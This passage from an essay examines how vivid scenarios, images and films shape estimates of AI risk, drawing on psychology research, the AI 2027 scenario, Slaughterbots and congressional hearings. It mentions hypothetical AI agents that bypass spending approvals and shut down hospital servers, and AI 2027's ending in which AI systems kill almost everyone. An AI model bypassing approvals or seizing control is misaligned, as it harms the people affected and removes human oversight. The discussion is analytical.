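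Some critics answer that the students understood the question differently. They may have taken "bank teller", listed beside "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and "probable" to mean a good fit with the description. Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman avoids the first problem because no participant saw both versions of the question. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. On average, the second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways in which relations could break down.

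A sudden break in relations is hard to picture, but it makes sense when an invasion causes it. Adding a cause can have the same effect in an AI scenario. In the invented story below, each step has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital group lets an AI agent manage its computer accounts | 70% | 70% |
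| The agent is told to cut costs by a deadline | 70% | 49% |
| It finds that it can bypass a spending approval | 70% | 34% |
| It shuts down servers that it wrongly labels as unused | 70% | 24% |
| Staff fail to notice until operating theatres lose their records | 70% | 17% |

The chance of the whole story is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. Yet the last row may seem more believable than a bare statement that an AI agent will disrupt a hospital, because the earlier rows explain how the disruption happens. A reader who accepts each step may think the whole story has close to a 70% chance.

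Multiplying the chances can also mislead in the other direction, because a critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a modest chance. If each step has a 90% chance, the same story has a 59% chance. Each step's chance also has to be conditional on the earlier steps, since an agent that has bypassed one approval may be much more likely to commit a further unauthorised act than it was at the start. The 17% figure covers only this particular story, so the chance of the hospital losing its records is higher if it could lose them in other ways.

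Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, covers a related effect. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis depends on how much support comes to mind for it and for its rival:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the rival)

Listing the parts of an event, or "unpacking" it, tends to bring more support for it to mind. When Tversky and Koehler asked about a randomly chosen person who had died in the previous year, participants put the probability of a natural cause at 58%. Other participants gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

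Suppose a legislator's support for "a serious AI incident this year" is 2 and her support for "no serious incident" is 8. Her judged probability of an incident is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. A report then divides the incident into a cyberattack, a fraud and a failure in a hospital. Her support for an incident rises to 3.5 and her judged probability to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, although she may already have known about all three. If the report had also described a year without a serious incident in as much detail, and raised her support for that from 8 to 14, her judged probability would have stayed at 20%. Describing only the incident in detail therefore makes the alternatives seem less likely.

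Unpacking an event into examples can also lower estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that this could happen when the examples were untypical. People thought death from disease less likely when it was described as death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. A far-fetched example in an AI risk report might weaken the report's case in the same way.

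Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then considered the win it had imagined more likely than the other group did. Musolff and colleagues proposed a similar process, mental simulation, to explain why irrelevant stories shifted people's estimates.

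How easily people can imagine an event can also affect how likely they think it is. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, rated their chance of catching it higher, while those who tried to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated it lower. Readers may therefore give too little weight to a hazard that is hard to picture, even if the evidence for it is good.

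### The "AI 2027" scenario

All of these effects could affect readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how AI might come to exceed human abilities. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, after China has stolen one of its models. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 AI systems with goals of their own use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and humans survive. Supplements give forecasts of computing power, security, timelines and the systems' possible goals.

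The authors gave several reasons for the detail. *AI 2027* explains that claims about the future are often vague, and that concrete predictions let others check later who was right. Drafting the whole course of events also helped the authors notice connections they had missed. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that they hoped to make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least to get critics to discuss specifics. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument does. This urgency could come from better understanding, or from the effects of imagination that Carroll and Sherman measured.

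Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the online forum LessWrong, cites that interview as a sign that readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Vance's remark shows that the scenario reached the White House, but is not evidence that it changed his estimate of any risk.

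In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the story conceivable but thinks it far more likely that events will turn out differently. He compares the scenario to the Linda problem, since people love vivid, concrete stories but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He also objects that the authors describe no other scenarios and do not say how likely those would be. This objection is too strong, because the scenario has two endings and its supplements contain numerical forecasts. But both endings share the same rapid progress until they diverge, so neither helps a reader picture a future in which AI advances slowly.

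In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of superhuman AI, criticises the scenario's method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Someone who plans a building project this way usually finishes late, because the plan leaves out delays that nobody can name in advance. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

Lifland told AXRP about a similar problem. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any one month leaves it out, but the event has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.97^24). A story built from the most likely version of each month therefore includes too few such events. The authors tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they should have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

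His general answer to the problem of detail is that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful even when each is improbable. He put the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Still, the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and government involvement. They also wrote the second ending partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), published about six weeks after the scenario, Kokotajlo called it just one particular scenario and put his own guess nearer to 2028.

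Many readers took the date in the title as the forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. It can fall well after the most likely year, because a forecaster who allows for long delays spreads much of the probability over later years. Lifland accepts that the title contributed to the confusion. He also accepted some technical criticisms of the forecasts behind the story, made by a critic writing as titotal, and changed the timelines model. He rejected titotal's arguments against the value of such scenarios in general.

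The forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, which the authors define as AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task, slipped from 2028 to about 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

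The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from the published report.

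Others draw different conclusions from the same period. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projected.

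The story could have influenced readers unduly even if its date proves correct. Someone who became convinced in April 2025 because OpenBrain seemed real would have had a poor reason for the belief. The story's detail made its predictions possible to grade, but this helps only readers who follow the grading. Those who remember the story and its title but none of the updates have missed several revisions to the forecast.

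### A path the reader had not considered

Marcus's comparison with Linda leaves out one legitimate reason to raise an estimate. A scenario may show a reader a route to an outcome that she had never thought of, whereas everyone who hears about Linda already knows that some bank tellers are feminists. Kokotajlo and his co-authors report that they learned of new routes this way. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives an example: working on the scenario led Alexander to think that AI would alarm people through hacking before bioterrorism, partly because the systems were improving so quickly at coding.

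Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes that the reader has already considered every possibility, so it does not cover a reader who learns of a new one. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of losing control of a powerful AI system at 10%, thinking only of a deliberate attack. A scenario then shows her how a company could lose control gradually by handing its research over to AI. If she thinks this has a 5% chance of happening without an attack, she should move to 15%. She might add a little more for similar routes she has overlooked. But if she ends at 40%, the new route accounts for only 5 of the 30 percentage points she added.

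Researchers could give one group of readers the full scenario and another a list of the same steps, without characters, dates or dialogue. Any increase in the second group's probability estimates would come from the steps themselves, and any further increase in the first group's would come from the storytelling.

A scenario also helps to test plans, even if it is unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many plans turn out not to work once someone thinks through how to carry them out. For example, a regulator who intends to order a shutdown in an emergency can discover, by working through a scenario, that nobody has the authority to give the order.

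A plausible path to an outcome is weaker evidence for that outcome if the writer went looking for the path. A skilled writer can find one to almost any ending, just as a tester with 1,000 runs can usually find one alarming transcript. Rival scenarios would help by describing other futures in the same detail. The *AI 2027* team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped.

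A failed attempt to write a scenario may be more informative than a successful one. Lifland said that the authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe required a delay of more than two or three months. They could not find a realistic one, because such an ending required more cooperation between governments than they thought plausible. This might reflect a real political obstacle. But Sherman's students also lowered their estimates when the symptoms were hard to imagine, so the ending may have seemed unrealistic partly because a few writers had trouble imagining it. If people who know more about diplomacy also failed to write such an ending, that would be better evidence of a political obstacle.

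## What photographs, films and robot pictures add

Readers of a written scenario have to picture its events for themselves. Photographs and film clips save them that effort and leave less doubt about what to picture. An image, like a story, can be good evidence, but one with no value as evidence can still change what people believe.

### Information, emotion and implied claims

Some images give readers information that the text lacks. A chart can show that a failure rate has tripled, and a screenshot can show exactly what an agent wrote before it deleted a file. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) gave 91 people in a mock courtroom exercise photographs, 3D visualisations or a 3D-printed model, and found that 3D imaging improved participants' understanding of the technical language. A reader who changes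 her mind because she understands the evidence better has not been unduly influenced.

Videos also stir stronger self-reported emotion than the same information does as text, according to *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a paper on how people judge victims of misfortune. Stronger emotional impact doesn't always increase sympathy, and can make people think worse of an innocent victim.

An image can also imply a claim about what the technology is. A humanoid robot on the cover of a report about chatbots suggests that the system has a body and wants something. The text may never say this, so a critic has no sentence to challenge.

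Neither the emotion a cover picture evokes nor the claim it implies should change a reader's estimate of how often a chatbot fails. A designer could put the same metal skull on the cover whether the chatbot fails 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1.

People sometimes give such pictures weight. In 2012 Eryn Newman and colleagues showed participants the names of celebrities, some with a photograph, and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim about each was true. A photograph made people more likely to agree, whether the claim was that the celebrity was alive or that the celebrity was dead. The same photograph can't be evidence for both claims, so it probably just made either one easier to imagine.

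### Gruesome photographs in mock trials

Courts have long faced this problem with photographs of injuries, which can both inform and horrify jurors. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The official notes to the rule define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one (quoted in Salerno and Phalen, 2020, *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses And Decision Making*).

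The word "substantially" makes the test favour admitting the picture, and judges usually admit it. In an Alabama case, the defendant objected to photographs of a crane stained with the plaintiff's blood, arguing that a picture without the blood would have shown the equipment's condition just as well. The state's supreme court allowed the photographs because they were relevant to the damages.

To study how such pictures affect jurors, psychologists give mock jurors the same written case and description of the injuries, but show photographs to only some of them. Rebecca Grady and colleagues combined these experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis. Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) report in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* that its main result was slightly more guilty verdicts after gruesome photographs than after neutral ones. The difference is larger when the comparison group sees no pictures,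 so part of the influence may come from having any picture at all, as with Newman's celebrities.

A trial consultant's experiment separates proper from improper influence unusually well. *The impact of graphic injury photographs on liability verdicts* (Edelman, 2009) adapted a real lawsuit about a baby who burned his hands in the steam from a vaporizer. Jurors first have to decide whether the vaporizer was defective or its warning labels were inadequate. Photographs of the burns have little bearing on that decision, but they can help jurors decide how much money the child should receive.

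| Photographs of the injury | Share who found for the child |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Burns, hours after the accident | 51% |
| Burns, and the healed hands a year later | 40% |

The burn photographs raised the damages, which was legitimate, but they also raised the share of people who blamed the manufacturer. The pictures of the healed hands were no more relevant to the design of the vaporizer, yet they cancelled the effect on blame without bringing the damages back down.

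Salerno and Phalen chose a case in which the photograph should have made no difference to liability. Both sides agreed that a guardrail had cut off a driver's leg. They disputed whether the manufacturer had knowingly undersized a part to save money. All 211 mock jurors read about the injury, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg. Those who saw it reported about half a point more disgust on a five-point scale. The more disgusted jurors were, the more they agreed with the plaintiff's arguments about the company's conduct and the less they agreed with the company's arguments.

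The spillover was small. Each extra point of disgust was associated with about a third of a point more agreement with the plaintiff on a seven-point scale, so the photograph's effect through disgust was about 0.17 of a point. Salerno and Phalen could randomly assign the photograph but not the disgust, so some people may have felt more disgusted because they already blamed the company.

Other studies differ on which pictures have this effect. In Jessica Salerno's *Seeing red* (2017), colour photographs of a murder victim increased convictions, but the same photographs in black and white did not. Jurors who saw the colour versions were 2.5 times more likely to convict than those who only heard the injuries described, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). In a second experiment, with 354 people, the colour photographs also made jurors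 less responsive to the strength of the defence's case.

Printing a disturbing picture in black and white may therefore help, and it keeps most of the information, but it is not a reliable remedy. In a Canadian experiment from 1997, photographs roughly doubled the share of guilty verdicts whether they were in colour or black and white, and Salerno and Phalen found no difference between a colour and a black-and-white picture of the leg.

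Additional pictures may matter less than the first one. In her master's thesis, *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, Bean (2020) compared showing four different gruesome photographs with showing one for the same total time, and found no significant difference in verdicts. In her other experiment, showing a photograph did not change verdicts.

The effect also depends on who is in the picture. *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs Depend on the Victim's Race* reports that photographs of a dead woman's body increased guilty verdicts among White participants if she was White or Latina, but not if she was Black. If officials react the same way, a report that illustrates an AI harm with one victim's photograph could make the harm seem more or less serious depending on the victim's race.

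The courtroom results are a poor guide to the effect of a robot picture, which is more likely to frighten people than to disgust them. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments to find out which emotions explain the effect on verdicts. Disgust helped explain it in three of the six experiments that tested disgust, including the best ones, but fear did not in five out of six. A verdict is also a judgement about blame, and fear may matter more when people estimate the chance of a future harm. The closest parallel would be a photograph of someone injured by an AI-controlled machine. It might lead officials to think worse of the developer's precautions, even though it does not show them.

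All nine experiments used mock jurors, who knew that nobody would go to prison. Van Doorn and colleagues want researchers to test real judges, who may react more emotionally because more is at stake, but who also discuss cases with colleagues.

### Frightening climate images

A frightening picture may change how able people feel to act on a risk, as well as how much it worries them. In 2013 Saffron O'Neill and colleagues asked people in Britain, the United States and Australia to sort pictures about climate change in two ways, by how important each made the issue feel and by how able each made them feel to act. Pictures of climate impacts, such as floods, made the issue feel important but left people feeling less able to act, while pictures of energy technology, such as solar panels, made them feel more able. Julia Metag and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Germany, Austria and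 Switzerland.

In these sorting exercises, people compared pictures and reported their own reactions, so the results do not show that a flood photograph stopped anyone from acting. A 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would. Frightening messages generally moved attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do.

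A legislator, unlike a member of the public looking at a picture of a flood, can introduce a bill. But if she sees only pictures of catastrophe, she may overlook modest measures that would reduce the risk, such as requiring logs of what AI agents do.

### Robot pictures and science fiction

Stock pictures of AI often show white humanoid robots, glowing brains or a metal finger reaching towards a human one. In a 2023 guide for the project Better Images of AI, Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte argue that these pictures create unrealistic expectations and hide the people who build and run the systems. A reader who imagines AI as a humanoid robot may look for malice in an incident that happened because someone forgot to remove a permission.

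Measuring the pictures' effect is harder than arguing about what they imply. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people choose which films to watch, so the films may not have caused the opposition. In a 2016 survey of 379 older adults by Shyam Sundar and colleagues, however, those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. In a field experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people found a humanlike robot less eerie if they had read a science-fiction story before meeting it.

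None of these studies measured whether a robot on the cover changes a reader's estimate of risk. A direct test would give three groups the same incident report, illustrated with a humanoid robot for the first group, a screenshot of the system involved for the second and no picture for the third. Each reader would then estimate the chance of another incident. Without such results, the claim that robot pictures exaggerate fear rests on analogy with courtroom photographs and on guesses about what readers infer from the pictures.

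### "Slaughterbots" at the UN arms talks

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released a short fictional film called "Slaughterbots" with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It shows tiny drones that recognise a person, fly to that person's head and set off an explosive charge. In the film, terrorists get hold of the drones and use them for mass killings around the world.

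Diplomats were meeting in Geneva that week to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Russell presented the film there at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted, according to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). He also warns at the end of the film that the technology already exists and that there is little time left to act. His warning is about the technology, but a viewer who has just watched the massacres could easily think it applies to the whole plot.

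Paul Scharre, a weapons specialist at the Center for a New American Security, objected in an op-ed that the film's "slick production quality helps to gloss over its leaps of logic" (excerpted in CNAS 2017). Russell and three colleagues replied that the danger comes from scale, because a few people could launch huge numbers of weapons that need no individual operators. They argued that a treaty could keep manufacturers from mass-producing such weapons.

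Scharre disagreed, replying in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the necessary explosives are common in war zones such as Syria but hard to obtain in developed countries or smuggle into them. He accepted that smaller drone attacks were already happening. In the same reply, which CNAS (2018) also excerpts, he observed that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about how governments and societies will respond. The film presents a feasible weapon and a disputed political forecast in the same realistic style, so viewers get no help telling them apart.

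Wareham (2018) reports in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own account, that 86 countries took part in that week's meeting. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda came out in favour of a ban over two weeks of meetings, bringing the number of supporters to 22. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States still opposed even a politically binding measure. The countries agreed to ten more days of talks in 2018, half of what the campaign had wanted. Wareham attributes their reluctance to spend more time mainly to concerns about money.

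Timing is the only evidence that the film won over the three new supporters. Governments usually settle such positions before they send a delegation, and the campaign had been lobbying them for years. There is better evidence that the film drew publicity. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017) reports extensive press coverage and discussion at think tanks, although CHAI is Russell's research centre and has an interest in the film's success. According to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021), the institute produced a sequel ahead of further UN talks, so it evidently thought the method worth repeating.

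### President Biden and "Mission: Impossible"

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, mentions that Biden had watched "Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One" at Camp David one weekend. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

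Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. He told the reporters that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed did not say that the film led to the order, but two days later Fortune (2023) quoted his remark in an article that said the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" it.

The timing makes a large effect unlikely. Biden discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas in July. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order, including two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of the president's science advisers. The film may have added to his sense of urgency, but the only evidence for that is Reed's remark, which describes another person's state of mind.

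The same report contains a better-supported example of influence. Biden saw fake AI images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to give priority to labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. Those demonstrations were vivid too, but unlike the fictional submarine, they were evidence of what existing AI systems could do, and the policy addressed that particular problem.

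### A rogue AI army at a House hearing

At a June 2025 House committee hearing on competition with China over AI, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a film clip during his opening statement. He said it showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The policy analyst Peter Wildeford identified the film as "The Matrix". Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* disputes this but says the clip showed an army of Mr Smiths. Smith, the villain of the Matrix series, multiplies in the sequels, so the clip may have come from one of those.

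According to Zvi, Krishnamoorthi had also shown footage of Chinese robot dogs. He then showed a picture to accompany a story that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence. Within a few minutes, the committee had seen an existing product, an illustrated anecdote and a science fiction scene, all in support of one argument.

In this case the decision-maker chose the film himself. In the same statement, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He was therefore already planning to legislate when he played the clip, and his use of it shows how he hoped to persuade others. Whether it persuaded them is unknown. Other members later asked about worrying results from laboratory tests, but they could have read about those before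 the hearing. To measure the clip's effect, someone would have had to ask them before and after it played how likely they thought a loss of control was.

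## How large the effects are in experiments with the public

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how vivid messages change the public's views, mostly on health, products and charities, and lately on AI. On average, vivid messages are slightly more persuasive than plain ones. But results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of any one report's effect.

### Vivid messages compared with plain ones

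In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Six years later, they and two colleagues suggested why people believe in the effect anyway. Participants in their experiments rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages changed their own attitudes no more than the plain ones did. A legislator who feels sure that a vivid story will sway her colleagues may be making the same mistake.

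*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combines the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) further than plain ones, and intentions to act 0.39 further. With a gap of 0.31, a person who received the vivid message would be more favourable than a person who received the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference.

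Without the most extreme results, the two figures drop to 0.17 and 0.22, and nearly half of the effect disappears. Blondé and Girandola still call their findings unchanged because both figures remain reliably above zero.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the averages needed to calculate its size, and most of those effects were probably small. Their test for missing studies was also close to significant (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions). They conclude that publication bias is unlikely, but the test can easily miss it with so few experiments.

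Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was pleasant, such as a product, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. Vividness may therefore do less to change attitudes in a report on AI risk, which is an unpleasant topic. Personal testimony had relatively large effects on intentions, while making abstract material concrete had relatively small ones.

The effect was also larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message. This result fits the availability heuristic better than Shedler and Manis's mock custody case did, but it comes from eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. The experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, so topic or memory may not be the cause of the differences in effect size.

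### What the average means for a single report

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, come closest to showing what effect a story will have in a particular report on its particular readers. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice a writer can make, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. They express each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if two versions of a message persuade equally well. The median of the 30 average effects was about 0.10.

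They also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range where the effect in a new, similar study would plausibly fall. The more familiar confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect, and it can be narrow even when the results of individual studies vary widely.

| Choice | Studies | Average r | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid instead of plain | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
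| Narrative instead of non-narrative | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Statistics instead of a narrative as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Identifiable victim instead of an unidentifiable one | 41 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Text with pictures instead of text alone | 20 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Strong threat instead of a weak one | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

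O'Keefe and Hoeken suggest picturing persuasiveness on a scale like an IQ test's, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, a correlation of 0.10 is a difference of 3 points. Making a message vivid adds between 4 and 5 points on average, but in a new case the vivid version could plausibly score from 5 points lower to 15 points higher. If the effects follow a bell curve, the vivid version would be less persuasive in about one new case in six, and a version with an identifiable victim would be less persuasive in about one in three.

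The vividness row uses the same 37 experiments on attitudes as Blondé and Girandola, including those with extreme results, so it does not independently support their findings. The row on threats helps to interpret the fear-appeal research by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included comparisons with no message as well as with a milder one. This row compares only strong and weak threats. Its average effect is modest, and its prediction interval is the widest of all 30.

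Knowing the kind of message or audience hardly narrows the range of likely effects. Narratives in print, the closest match to a written report, had an average advantage of about 0.06, with a prediction interval that extended down to −0.13. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 averages for particular kinds of message or audience, and for 90 of them the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. They could test only conditions that earlier researchers had recorded, so a subtler condition may still matter.

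Only two choices had prediction intervals entirely above zero. One was adding evidence, which had a larger average effect than vividness. The other was a sales technique that briefly confuses people before making the offer.

These figures measure the difference in effect between two versions of a message, so two versions of an incident report could each change many minds and still produce a figure near zero. A small difference can also matter when a vote is close. A single experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists, because an experiment needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and the median study had 161.

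### When stories beat statistics

The table shows almost no average difference between statistics and narratives as evidence, perhaps because each is more persuasive in some situations. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more influential when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more influential when engagement was low, as with a mild threat or one that affected other people.

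An AI risk report can fall on both sides of this line. A legislator who reads about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself is reading about health and a severe threat, but the harm happened to somebody else's child. If she has a teenager herself, the anecdote will probably influence her more. An official comparing error rates in software for another department has little reason to be emotionally engaged, so the table of rates may persuade him more than an anecdote would.

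This seems to conflict with Blondé and Girandola's finding that vividness helped less on unpleasant topics. But the two meta-analyses made different comparisons. Freling and colleagues compared stories with statistics, while many of the experiments in Blondé and Girandola's analysis kept the evidence the same and changed only the wording or pictures. An unpleasant topic could make stories more influential than statistics and still leave little for vivid wording to add.

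### How vividness can distract from the argument

Eight of the 37 attitude experiments in Blondé and Girandola's analysis found the vivid message less persuasive, although some of these results were probably due to chance. The clearest case is Frey and Eagly's experiment on publicising terrorist threats, which involved 171 students. Those who heard the vivid editorial were 0.46 standard deviations less favourable to its position than those who heard the non-vivid version. Like Smith and Shaffer, Frey and Eagly blamed distraction.

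Suppose a report recommends that hospitals keep logs of what AI agents do, and opens with an agent that insults a nurse while deleting her files. The insult is the most memorable part, but it has nothing to do with logs. A reader may vividly remember that the agent was rude without understanding why the hospital took two days to find out which files were missing.

If this explanation is right, vivid details that illustrate the argument should work better than details that compete with it. Smith and Shaffer found this with their drink-driving messages. But Blondé and Girandola found no reliable difference between experiments in which the vivid material fitted the argument and those in which it did not. Their estimate is imprecise and depends on judging fit from published descriptions, so I would not treat it as a refutation.

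Vivid material can also backfire by giving readers more to object to. Vividness improved attitudes more in experiments where people wrote down more favourable thoughts, although only six experiments measured this. For example, a detailed story about a hospital may make readers think its managers were unusually careless, which weakens the case for regulating anyone else.

A message can persuade less without being fairer. The reader who misses the argument about logs has given too little weight to good evidence, and she may also have overreacted to the insult.

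### The identifiable victim effect

In October 1987 an 18-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas. Her family received more than $700,000 in donations, which could have saved many more children if spent on preventive health care. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, use her case to introduce the idea that society will spend far more to save identifiable victims than statistical ones. Her case is a single vivid example, so it cannot show how people usually respond.

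Jenni and Loewenstein consider four possible causes:

- People know more about an identifiable victim, and the details are vivid.
- An identifiable victim will almost certainly die without help, while statistical deaths are only probable.
- The victim makes up the whole of the group at risk.
- The decision comes after the accident instead of before it, which makes questions of blame harder to avoid.

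Researchers used short scenarios to vary several factors separately, including vividness and the share of the group at risk who could be saved. They asked people how important it was to save the victims or reduce the risk. The share who could be saved mattered most, and vividness did not explain the effect.

That share depends partly on how someone describes the group. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of millions of passengers, but if one crash kills all 120 people on board, they are 120 out of 120. Similarly, a voice-cloning gang's 40 victims could be 40 of a bank's two million customers or 40 of the 50 people the gang telephoned. Both descriptions can be true, but the second may seem more alarming.

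Much of the later research measured donations. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect made them give less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones.

More recent evidence casts doubt on the effect itself. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley covered 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, according to a signed peer review by the psychologist Gilad Feldman. The largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues, including Feldman, corrected the meta-analysis for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

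The same team also repeated the 2007 research on donations in a large new experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, or at most 0.3% allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Donors in these studies decided how much to help a stranger. They were not asked to estimate how likely a harm was or how many people it affected, so an identifiable victim could still distort a reader's judgement of risk without making her more generous.

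### One victim or many in stories about AI

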